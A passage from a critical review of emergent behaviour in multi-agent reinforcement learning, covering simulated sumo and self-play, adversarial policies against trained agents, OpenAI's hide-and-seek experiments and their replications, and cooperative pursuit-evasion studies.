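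This comparison is good evidence that tackling and kicking came from the contest, because agents that kept earning the exploration reward for standing did not develop them properly. It also suggests that balance came from that reward, because those agents could stand too. Bansal and colleagues found that the reward was crucial for learning anything at all. A sumo wrestler's ability to stand therefore isn't emergent in the working sense, though its particular stance might be.

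### Older opponents

Self-play needs a rule for choosing opponents. When two agents always trained against each other's latest version, one soon got ahead and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues instead drew each opponent at random from saved versions, and used a number δ to set how far back the draw could go. At round 1000, δ = 1 allows only the latest version, δ = 0.5 allows any version since round 500, and δ = 0 allows any version since the start.

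Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents under four values of δ and matched them against one another. Humanoids trained with δ = 0.5 won 63% of their matches on average, compared with 25% for those trained against only the latest opponent. Ants did best when trained against the full history of opponents, winning 50%, compared with 34% for those trained against only the latest. The researchers suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a decent opponent, while an untrained humanoid falls within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from fighting it.

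Even so, long training produced policies that did well against familiar opponents but poorly against agents from a separate run. Training three policies together, with each one competing against the others and their past versions, produced much stronger humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants.

Bansal and colleagues make the usual argument for self-play, that it provides a natural curriculum. But in their experiments, training against the latest opponent, the most evenly matched one available, gave the worst results, and the humanoids could not start without a reward for standing. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large numbers of agents, makes the more cautious claim that competition magnifies a curriculum the environment already supports but is not a curriculum by itself.

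### What the agents did

In the blocking game, the humanoid blocker learned to raise an arm, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. Ants running to their goals used their legs to topple each other. Humanoid sumo wrestlers adopted a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged, and the other stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right when close to the ball, and the goalkeeper moved in response.

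None of the rewards was specifically for ducking, butting or sidestepping, so these are clear cases of emergence in the working sense. Ducking under an arm is also interpersonal, unlike the stance. The evidence for all of them is video highlights that Bansal and colleagues selected. They don't report how often an agent ducked or sidestepped, or how much more often it won when it did, and they note that runs with different random starting values often produced different behaviour. The videos show that these movements occurred, but they are weaker evidence for describing the sidestep and the kicker's movements as "fooling" the opponent, which implies an effect on the other agent.

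### A wrestler in the wind

Bansal and colleagues measured only one skill, balance, outside the contest. They put a trained humanoid wrestler in the ring alone, replaced its observations of the opponent with zeros, and pushed it with simulated wind. After 50 steps without wind, a gust of a set force struck every 50 steps and weakened by a tenth at each step. The trial ended when the humanoid fell or left the ring, or after 500 steps. For comparison, they ran the same test on a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent.

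| Force of gust | Wrestler: average steps before falling | Walker: average steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker at the lower forces, but only 28 steps longer at the highest. Even in the lightest wind it averaged 372 steps out of 500, so it fell or left the ring in many trials. Under the strongest gusts, the walker still lasted an average of about 45 steps after the first gust. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a post announcing the work, describes the results more favourably, saying that the wrestler stayed upright and walkers "would fall over immediately".

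The test shows that the wrestler's balance didn't depend on seeing an opponent and carried over to a kind of push the wrestler had never experienced. But it can't show that the wrestler needed opponents to learn to balance. The walker had learned to move forward and had never been pushed, while the wrestler had been rewarded for standing still in a ring and then shoved many thousands of times. A fairer comparison would be with a humanoid trained alone to stand while random forces struck it.

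### Balance without an opponent

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, came close to this comparison at DeepMind a few months earlier. They trained single agents, rewarded mainly for forward speed, on obstacle courses that a program generated afresh for each episode, with hurdles, gaps, walls and overhead platforms. A two-legged walker confined to two dimensions learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. A four-legged body learned to climb some obstacles and go round others.

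Jumping and crouching are emergent in the same sense as ducking in the blocking game, because the reward has no term for them. Balance again isn't emergent, because it was rewarded directly. The humanoid earned a small reward for every timestep on which it had not fallen, and a fall ended its episode. The other two bodies earned a small reward for keeping the torso upright.

Varied terrain helped agents in much the same way that opponents helped the wrestlers. Agents trained on hurdles tended to cope better with unfamiliar friction, rubble and slopes than agents trained on flat ground, although the advantage was clear only in some tests. The walker also learned faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got higher than on courses that mixed high and low ones, so a designer can supply the rising difficulty that self-play is supposed to provide.

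Heess and colleagues also tested their humanoid with random forces on the torso and on see-saws, neither of which it had encountered in training. They describe its robustness as moderately large but give only a video, so we can't compare it with the wrestler in the table. Still, the result shows that a humanoid can learn to keep its balance, and to withstand some unexpected pushes, without interacting with another agent.

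An opponent adds difficulty that the designer doesn't have to build. Heess and colleagues had to write a generator for every type of obstacle, while Bansal and colleagues needed only a flat arena and a rule for winning. Some skills also require an opponent. An agent alone could learn to crouch under a bar, but not to time a sidestep to another agent's charge.

### Winning without standing up

After Bansal and colleagues released their trained policies, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at Berkeley looked for opponents that could beat these policies. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), they kept each policy fixed as a "victim" and trained a new opponent against it. The opponent could not see inside the victim's network or directly alter its observations. It could only move its own body, and it was rewarded only for winning. Because the victim no longer changed, ordinary single-agent learning was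 enough. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the normal blocker won 47% of its games against the released runner, while the resulting blocker won 86%. The resulting blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to show how the adversarial blocker beat it. They replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a constant, set to a typical starting position. This raised the normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker, the blinded runner won 99% of its games. The adversary was therefore hardly an obstacle, and it had beaten the sighted runner because the sight of its body led the runner's network to output bad movements.

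The victims could cope with unfamiliar opponents that had not been optimised against them. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and *You Shall Not Pass*, even though the random opponents produced activity in the victims' networks that was almost as unusual as the activity the adversaries produced.

The attack was less successful elsewhere. A humanoid that lies down loses at sumo, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two victims, less often than the best normal opponents did. The attack did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the victim observes fewer numbers describing an ant's pose, 15 compared with 24 for a humanoid. But an ant is also harder to topple, and their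 comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Some of the wins also depend on the rules. Gleave and colleagues counted any game in which the runner failed as a win for the blocker, but under the original reward a blocker that is on the ground at the end gets 0. In sumo, they counted a victim that fell untouched as beaten, while Bansal and colleagues counted this as a draw. The victims' failures are real under either set of rules, since a runner that falls on its own still gets −1000, but the original rules rewarded opponents less for finding them.

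The obvious fix is to train the victim against its adversary. This cut the adversary's wins to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its ability, although the normal blocker now won 57% of games. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one. These lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which Gleave and colleagues found somewhat encouraging because the adversaries now relied on a physical tactic instead of confusing the runner.

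Research on both attacks and defences has continued. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a language model to help attack trained agents, cites several later methods for training adversarial policies and one paper that, according to its title, offers a provable defence.

The blinded runner is the most informative result for judging the original claim of robust skill. In the wind test, Bansal and colleagues had set the wrestler's observations of its opponent to zero, which removed the input that the adversaries exploit. A wrestler can therefore do well in the wind and still fall over when it sees an opponent kneeling. Its balance was robust to forces on its body, but self-play had exposed it to only a narrow range of opponent behaviour.

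### Two against one

In *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, Wang, Das and Millard (2023) extended simulated sumo to teams. They started with two four-legged wrestlers already trained to play and trained a third, the weakest of the three, to help one of them push the other out of the ring. The team's score, which counts a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a timeout as 0, began below zero and averaged between 0.15 and 0.47 after training.

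Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they never phased out the step-by-step reward. The new wrestler earned reward whenever it or its partner moved towards the opponent and whenever the opponent moved away, so it was directly rewarded for most of what a joint push involves. The score is also an ambiguous measure of cooperation. The team lost if either member left the ring, so the newcomer could raise the score just by learning not to fall out. But the team's wins became quicker during training, which suggests that the newcomer was also helping to push. Comparing these matches with ones in which the newcomer stood still at a safe distance would have shown how much it helped.

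## Hiding, shelters and tools in hide-and-seek

The sumo ring contained only the wrestlers, so everything they learned concerned their own bodies or their opponent's. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI added boxes and ramps and had two teams play hide-and-seek. The agents received no reward for touching objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders still learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb into them, and each team kept finding ways to counter the other's latest tactic. Later experiments reproduced much of this sequence. However, little of what the agents learned carried over to other tasks, and one of their most famous tactics depends on a quirk of the simulator.

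### The rules

A game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square play area 18 metres across, with randomly placed walls and rooms. The play area also contains two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 (40%), the seekers can't move and no agent receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets a reward of +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area gets −10.

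Each agent is a sphere that can push itself in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent observes other agents and objects only if they are in a 135-degree cone in front of it with nothing in the way, though it also has 30 range sensors pointing in all directions. Grabbing and locking were built in, but the agents had to learn which objects to grab, where to take them and when to lock them.

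Hiders and seekers all shared one policy network, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent a separate network, which produced the same six stages but needed more games. During training, the critic received the full state of the game, including what was hidden from the agents.

A hider that pushes a box on the first step can't receive any reward for it until the preparation phase ends, 96 steps later. The discount factor γ was 0.998, so when the algorithm evaluates that push, the first reward after preparation still has about 83% of its value (0.998⁹⁶ ≈ 0.83).

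### Six stages

Baker and colleagues divide training into six stages:

1. *Running and chasing.* Seekers learn to pursue hiders, and hiders learn to run away. As the seekers improve, running earns the hiders less, and anything that blocks a seeker's view becomes more valuable.
2. *Shelter building* appears after about 25 million games. During preparation, hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them. A seeker outside a closed shelter gets −1 on every step however well it chases, so it needs a way in.
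3. *Ramp use* takes another 75 million games. A seeker drags a ramp to the shelter, climbs it and jumps inside. A shelter is now safe only if the seekers can't bring a ramp to it.
4. *Ramp defence* follows about 10 million games later. Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, but it is too far from the shelter to be of use.
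5. *Box surfing* appears after 380 million games in total. A seeker drags a loose box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, moves onto the box and rides it to the shelter. Every loose box is now a danger to the hiders.
6. *Surf defence.* Hiders lock the boxes they don't need before they build the shelter. Their reward keeps falling even so, probably because one or two hiders often run out of time to lock everything.

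The order fits the idea that each tactic creates the reason for the next, since hiders gain nothing from locking ramps until seekers can use them. The time between stages varies widely. Ramp defence came quickly, perhaps because the hiders could already drag and lock boxes. Box surfing took about 270 million more games. It requires a long series of moves, and a seeker gains nothing from performing only half of them.

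By these figures, ramp defence appears after about 110 million games. Baker and colleagues also report in the same paper that their default model needed 132.3 million games to reach it, or 31.7 billion time steps over 34 hours of training. They don't explain the difference, but the counts in the list are approximate, and a tactic might be visible for some time before a run qualifies as having reached the stage. The 132.3 million figure is better for comparing amounts of training because it belongs to a specific model.

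The evidence for the stages comes from recorded games and from measurements, over three training runs, of how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The measurements support shelter building better than box surfing. Hiders moved and locked many more boxes during preparation once they built shelters, while surfing only slightly increased box movement later in the game. The paper acknowledges that the distance an object moved doesn't show where it went, so the case for surfing depends mainly on watching games.

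Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI said in its announcement that it hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing therefore surprised the game's designers, so it meets the surprise test of emergence, although they reported their expectation only afterwards.

### Scale and variety

The sequence depended on training at a very large scale. By default, the algorithm updated the network from batches of 64,000 chunks of experience, each ten time steps long. As long as a batch had at least 32,000 chunks, increasing its size shortened the training time but barely changed the number of games needed. OpenAI reported that with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games allotted. A likely reason is that useful accidents with boxes are rare early in training, so a small batch contains too few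 of them to outweigh the noise.

At this scale, the later stages also depended on centralised training, in which the critic had access to the full state of the environment. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agents could observe, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

Random variation between games mattered just as much. The researchers made the games more uniform step by step and counted how many stages appeared:

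| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls make the clearest difference, because a wall already provides one side of a shelter and a hider needs fewer boxes to complete it. In two of the one-against-one versions without walls, the hiders ran away and carried a box along as a movable shield, which takes less work than building a shelter. Varying the layout at random may also help the agents learn, because some layouts probably allow a single push to close a gap, which gives the agents early experience of what boxes can do.

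Smaller design changes, such as a different minimum number of elongated boxes or a separate lock for each agent instead of one shared by the team, could also greatly increase the amount of training needed. Baker and colleagues call the sequence "fairly robust" as long as the games are random enough. That description fits the versions in the top half of the table, but the randomness condition excludes many games.

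### One hider or three

Whether shelters count as emergent under Altmann and colleagues' formula depends on whether one hider can build them alone. A lone hider can, since all six stages appeared in the one-against-one games with walls. In one recorded game, a lone hider locked both ramps and then built a shelter from two boxes and an interior wall. Some large shelters might still require a teammate.

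When hiders were defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, and note that hiders often fetch separate boxes for the same shelter. The increases are modest for teams two and three times the size, which may be partly because the number of boxes is limited. They are also weak evidence of coordination, because two hiders that took no account of each other would still lock more boxes than one.

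Better evidence comes from a simpler version of the game called the quadrant environment. It has one fixed room with one or two doors, two boxes, and a ramp that the agents can't lock. The agents went through the first four stages here as well, but the hiders defended against the ramp by pulling it into the room and then blocking the doors with the boxes. In one recorded game, a hider brought the ramp inside while its partner dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over. Passing a box only makes sense if another agent can take it, so this behaviour is interpersonal in a way that two hiders each fetching a box is not. A count of how often hiders did this would be stronger evidence than a single game.

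### Skill and loopholes

Box surfing works because the designers defined the "move" action as a force applied to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. The "grab" action binds the agent to an object, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can push itself forward and take the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing their body forward pushes the crate back.

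One way to separate intended skills from loopholes is to ask which behaviours would survive if the simulator worked as its designers intended. Shelters would survive because they rely on solid boxes and locks that hold. Climbing ramps and locking them out of reach would also survive, but box surfing would not. Surf defence is a sensible use of locks, but agents would have no reason to learn it without surfing. The first four of the six stages therefore depend on the game as intended, the fifth is an exploit, and the sixth is its countermeasure.

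Surfing is still interesting, and it isn't easy, because the seeker has to combine dragging, climbing and steering. But it is a poor example of agents learning about the physical world. The paper lists other exploits, such as hiders that ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Baker and colleagues say that preventing such behaviour is a problem for future research. They also think the game in its current form probably won't produce more than six stages.

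### Adding food

Baker and colleagues put food in the middle of the play area to see whether hiders would adapt their shelters to a second goal. Hiders could eat the food only after the preparation phase, when they were close to it and every hider was out of sight. They learned to build their shelter around the food. The amount they ate fell as seekers learned to chase, rose when hiders first built shelters, levelled off when seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against ramp use.

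In a harder version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider came near and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. The best solution was a shelter large enough to cover the whole square. Hiders learned to build one after about 15 billion time steps when the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, and after about 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. At a quarter, hiders ignored the food, although it still earned a reward, and built a small shelter for themselves.

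The most surprising result came from a game in which visibility didn't matter. Seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost a point for each one the seekers earned. During the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, the three hiders trapped both seekers in a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box when they finished. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as they could.

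The hiders took about 70 billion time steps to learn to trap the seekers. They learned it in half the time when the researchers removed a penalty for hiders that went near the walls, and in that version one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers. Trapping is more clearly interpersonal than building a shelter, because without the seekers a viewer would see only hiders enclosing an empty corner. It also depends heavily on a rule of the game that leaves the seekers helpless while the hiders enclose them.

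### Curiosity instead of opponents

If having opponents matters, agents without them should learn less. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with *intrinsic motivation*, methods that reward an agent for exploring rather than for achieving a goal. The simplest method counts how often the agent has been in each state. Here, the reward for being in state S was 0.1/√N(S), where N(S) is the number of visits so far. The reward is 0.1 for the first visit and 0.01 for the hundredth, so the agent gains most by reaching states it has rarely visited.

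The result depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions, an agent moved around and pushed boxes often, because moving a box was the only way to reach a new state. When the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes, the boxes moved much less. There were so many possible combinations that almost any movement led to a new state, so the agent could collect its reward without touching a box.

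A more advanced method, random network distillation, did slightly better with the full set of observations. It trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random parameters, and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations.

The comparison supports a practical advantage of competition. With counting, a researcher has to decide in advance that the positions of boxes matter, while hide-and-seek agents started to use boxes without that hint. The comparison is weaker evidence for the broader claim that competition leads to more "human-relevant" skills. The researchers measured how far agents and objects moved, but they judged by watching that shelters were more meaningful than boxes pushed about without a visible purpose. Hide-and-seek was also more likely to produce behaviour that people recognise, because people chose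 the game and already know what hiding is, while a curious agent has no reason to build anything we would recognise.

### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere. They took a network trained on hide-and-seek, replaced its final layer with a fresh one, and trained it on a new task for a single agent. They compared it with a network trained by counting and with one that started from scratch. There were five tasks:

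- In *Object Counting*, the agent watches six boxes move left or right behind walls and has to report later how many went each way. Here the researchers left the policy network unchanged and trained only an added output to give the answer.
- In *Lock and Return*, it has to find a box in a set of six rooms, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In *Sequential Lock*, it has to lock four boxes in an order it can discover only by trying, using ramps to get from room to room.
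- In *Construction from Blueprint*, it has to put a box on each of up to four marked sites.
- In *Shelter Construction*, it has to surround a cylinder with boxes.

Training on hide-and-seek helped slightly with *Lock and Return*, *Sequential Lock* and *Construction from Blueprint*. On *Object Counting*, it did slightly worse than training with count-based exploration. On *Shelter Construction*, the hide-and-seek network reached the same final reward as a network trained from scratch, but took a little longer.

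That last result is the most striking because building shelters was the skill the agents had practised most. In this task the agent builds around an object in an empty room instead of enclosing itself, but if the agents had learned a general skill of closing gaps with boxes, it should still have given them a head start. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are too entangled for further training to reuse them separately, and that the gains on the other tasks came from reusing the way the network represents its surroundings.

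They also tested networks from each of the six stages. On *Lock and Return*, performance rose from stage to stage, and the stage-six network did 20% better than the stage-one network, which suggests better memory or navigation. On the two building tasks, performance depended little on the stage. The stage-one network, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the others. On *Object Counting*, the stage-one network did best, and later training removed its advantage.

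The agents were more flexible within the game. Without further training, hiders coped with teams of four to six and with three or four ramps, and their reward fell only gradually, so they hadn't memorised particular layouts. What they had learned worked across many versions of hide-and-seek but helped little in a task with a different purpose, so it seems to lie somewhere between a fixed routine and a general building skill.

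*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) offers a possible reason why agents that do better at a game don't always learn more useful knowledge. A hider learned from images to avoid capture, and its network learned to register whether the hider was visible. Faster hiders usually did better at the game, but the networks of weaker hiders learned more about their surroundings, perhaps because an agent that can outrun its pursuer has little need to know where the walls are.

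### Replications and later versions

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) made the closest replication in *SRL*, using a system they built for training on thousands of processors at once. They used the same environment settings, network design and training parameters as the original. Their agents went through the stages of running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps, and reached the last stage up to five times faster than the original agents, measured in hours of training. The existing open-source systems they tried couldn't handle the batch sizes the game requires, which is probably one reason the original result had so few replications even though its code was public.

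Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the playground without making the games longer, so hiders had further to go in the same preparation time. The agents still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long with the same computing power. Both experiments support the first four stages, but the stages Mei and colleagues describe don't include box surfing.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, reproduced the four stages of the quadrant version with half as much experience as ordinary self-play. Their algorithm often starts a game from a situation that came up earlier in training, rather than from the beginning. It favours situations in which the critic's estimates are changing quickly or the two sides' estimates disagree, because the agents probably still have something to learn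 there. While hiders are learning to build, for example, it often starts a game with a hider already next to a box.

They explain the benefit with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player must win n rounds in a row to get any reward. Random play succeeds once in 3ⁿ attempts, which for ten rounds is once in 59,049. A learner that can practise the last round first, then the last two, and so on, needs experience that grows only in proportion to n. Building a shelter is similar because several moves have to succeed before any of them earns a reward. The reduction in experience suggests that the agents originally used much of it to reach useful situations by chance.

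Yi Wu worked on the original game and both of these follow-ups, so they are not fully independent confirmation, but they do show that the first four stages don't depend on OpenAI's training system.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) changed much of the original setup. Its agents are drones that can fly, so it has no ramps. Running and chasing reappeared, as did a form of shelter building in which hiders used movable props to close doors and windows. But hiders earned a reward for each opening they closed, and they trained on four levels of increasing difficulty. In a comparison run without those levels, they had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. Closing openings is therefore not emergent in the working sense. The study also treats seekers flying in through windows as equivalent to ramp use, which is a loose comparison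 because no seeker moves an object to get in.

The paper's claim to be faster mistakenly compares different units. It compares shelters after 2.3 million steps with the original 25 million, but the original figure counts games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. The true gap is therefore far larger than claimed, but it is weak evidence about efficiency because one set of agents was rewarded for closing doors and the other wasn't. As in the original, some unintended behaviours did appear unprompted. Some seekers passed through walls when hit at high speed, and some hiders sat in corners to avoid a penalty for collisions.

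*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent version, replaces reinforcement learning with general-purpose AI models that already have broad knowledge from earlier training. One hider and one seeker, each controlled by a model, see the scene as images, act by writing short Python programs, and add lessons to a written playbook after every round of five games. Hiders built a shelter with panels by round 4, and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10. One seeker fell short on a jump, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

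That is roughly 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million. *AgentGarten* presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency in its summary, but later warns that the numbers aren't a direct ratio, because its agents already know what ramps and walls are. The 2019 experiment is also famous, and a model's training text from the web may well have included descriptions of it, including the shelters and ramps. The new agents still had to work out how to carry out these ideas from images, which is a real achievement, but this doesn't show whether they would have thought of them in a game that nobody had written about. That doubt doesn't apply to Baker's agents, which started with random parameters.

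## Pursuit, evasion and cooperative hunting

Hide-and-seek agents learned to chase before they learned to use boxes and ramps. Predator-prey tasks, also called pursuit-evasion games, involve only the chase. One or more pursuers try to catch an evader in an arena that usually contains nothing else. Trained pursuers surround the evader, cut off its escape and sometimes split into chasers and blockers, even though they are often rewarded only for the catch. It is hard to tell whether they are cooperating or just reacting to the other agents' positions.

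### Catching something faster

Many experiments adapt a simple two-dimensional world used in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which is also the source of the "physical deception" task discussed later. Agents are usually discs, and a pursuer catches the evader by touching it. In most versions, every agent observes the positions of all the others, so none can hide, and the pursuers have no separate channel for messages.

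A pursuer that is faster than the evader can catch it alone by running straight at it, so researchers who want to see teamwork make the pursuers slower. On an unlimited plane, a single slower pursuer can never catch an evader that runs directly away, but a group can if it starts out around the evader.

Suppose the evader runs in a straight line at speed 1 and a pursuer has speed k, which is less than 1. Let φ be the angle between the evader's heading and the direction in which the pursuer lies. The pursuer can reach some point on the evader's path in time if φ is less than 90° and

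sin φ ≤ k.

Each pursuer therefore closes off a wedge of escape directions. If a pursuer moves at 80% of the evader's speed, the wedge is about 106° wide, so three evenly spaced pursuers close off 319° of the 360°, and a fourth closes the gaps. At half the evader's speed, the wedge is only 60° wide and six pursuers are needed. Pursuers do better spread out because two side by side close off nearly the same wedge. A slower pursuer also has to intercept the evader by heading for where it is going. If it heads for where the evader is now, it falls in behind and never catches up.

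The formula treats the agents as points. *Containment strategies to capture one higher-speed evader in perfect encirclement formation* gives the corresponding angle for pursuers that can capture from a short distance. Walls also help the pursuers by blocking directions they would otherwise have to cover.

The circles formed by groups of eight pursuers in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* may not be emergent in the working sense, because according to Wang and colleagues the reward combined individual and group terms to encourage good formation. Li (2023) similarly complains that most earlier methods in swarm research used handcrafted rewards that encouraged swarming. Li instead gave predators +1 for a catch and prey −1 for being caught, and still found a wide range of behaviours.

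### Speed, numbers and shared rewards

Biologists call hunting collaborative when the predators take complementary roles, such as one lion driving the prey while another blocks its escape. Reports of collaborative hunting in birds, reptiles and fish have made it less certain that this requires a large brain and perhaps *theory of mind* (the ability to represent what others know or want), as many have thought. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions under which simple learners would develop such roles.

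One, two or three pursuers hunted one evader in a square arena for up to 30 seconds. The pursuers' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the evader's. A catch earned +1, either for every pursuer or only for the one that made it, and any agent that left the arena lost 1. This made 15 conditions, because the two reward rules are the same for a lone pursuer. Each agent, including the evader, had its own network and learned independently over a million episodes, without the shared critic used in centralised training.

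Speed decided whether teamwork was worth anything. When pursuers matched or exceeded the evader's acceleration, even a lone one succeeded in 99% of episodes, and partners only shortened the hunt a little. Slow pursuers rarely succeeded alone, so Tsutsui and colleagues concentrated on them. They compared each group with what independent hunters would achieve:

Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ,

where H₁ is the success rate of one pursuer and Hₙ that of n pursuers that neither help nor hinder one another. If one pursuer succeeded 10% of the time, for example, two would succeed 19% of the time and three 27%. The real groups did much better than the formula predicts, except for pairs in which each pursuer kept its own reward. A success here includes driving the evader out of the arena without touching it.

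To see what the pursuers were doing, Tsutsui and colleagues divided the arena into 1,600 cells, counted how often each agent was in each cell, and correlated every pursuer's map with the evader's. A pursuer that follows the evader everywhere has a similar map. These are the correlations for slow pursuers, one figure per pursuer:

| Pursuers | Only the catcher is rewarded | All are rewarded |
|---|---|---|
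| One | 0.95 | – |
| Two | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.01 |
| Three | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

In pairs with a shared reward, one pursuer chased while the other kept to a small part of the arena and cut the evader off. Sharing matters because a blocker often sets up a catch that its partner makes. If only the catcher earns anything, blocking pays badly and both pursuers chase. In one example, a pair with individual rewards chased for the full 30 seconds without success, while a pair with a shared reward, starting from the same positions, made the catch in three. (Wolfpack, a hunting game discussed with other games about scarce resources, also varies the reward for joint captures.)

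With three pursuers, sharing the reward made little difference to the success rate. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the arena was small enough for pursuers with individual rewards to block the evader by using the arena's edges and one another's chasing. An extra pursuer can apparently make up for the lack of a shared reward, at least in a confined space.

### How much a blocker has to know

Tsutsui and colleagues then looked for the rule that produced these roles. When two pursuers shared a reward, activity in the last layers of their networks varied with each pursuer's distance to the evader. The partner's distance to the evader was not among the inputs, so the networks had learned to compute something like it.

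Next they wrote rules by hand for a pair of pursuers. One could chase, take a short cut or approach, and the other could chase or lie in ambush. The choice of rule depended on which pursuer was closer to the evader and whether the second was within a fixed distance of it. To ambush, the second pursuer went to a point near the top or bottom of the arena and stayed there. The handwritten pair moved much like the trained one.

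This is good evidence that complementary roles don't require theory of mind, since two comparisons of distance are enough to produce them. But it doesn't show that lions or chimpanzees hunt this way. Tsutsui and colleagues note that real hunts involve obstructed views, limited energy and signals between hunters, none of which they simulated. They also took the ambush points from the trained agents' behaviour, so although the handwritten rules show that little is needed to carry out an ambush, they don't show how hard it is to discover one.

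The pursuers also faced unfamiliar evaders, steered by ten men in their twenties who each used a joystick for 50 episodes in each of the five slow conditions. Success again rose with the number of pursuers, and the people escaped less often than the trained evader had. Lone pursuers sometimes stopped moving, which pairs and trios rarely did, apparently because the human players led them into positions they had not met in training. The arena was still the same square, though, and a blocker that waits at a favourite spot might do worse in a differently shaped arena.

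### Movement as a signal

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) interpret similar behaviour differently in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*. They place communication on a spectrum from the pheromone trails of ants to human language, and argue that pursuers communicate at the low end just by moving. A pursuer's new position changes what its teammates observe, and so can change what they do.

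Three pursuers chased one evader in a world that wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left and the evader can't run away forever. A catch earned 50, and every other step cost 0.1. The evader did not learn. At each step it took the heading θ with the lowest value of

U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is highest when the evader heads straight for the pursuer, and 1/rᵢ gives more weight to pursuers that are close. If three pursuers stand at equal distances and 120° apart, the terms cancel and U is 0 for every heading, so the rule no longer favours any way out. Encirclement therefore works especially well against this evader, quite apart from the wedges it closes off.

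Grupen and colleagues began training with pursuers faster than the evader and gradually slowed them to 60% of its speed. The trained pursuers did better at low speeds than a handwritten "pincer" strategy that surrounds the evader, and better than pursuers trained without seeing their teammates. In sample hunts they shifted position as their teammates moved, and occasionally moved away from the evader to keep the formation. These observations were the only direct evidence of signalling, and the paper describes them as qualitative.

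Grupen, Lee and Selman tried to measure the signals in their follow-up paper, *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021). Pursuers that trained from the start at 70% of the evader's speed never earned the capture reward. Training worked only when the researchers both slowed the pursuers gradually and included an early phase in which the pursuers learned from the experience of running straight at the evader. The pursuers therefore learned the formation after the researchers had supplied the basic chase.

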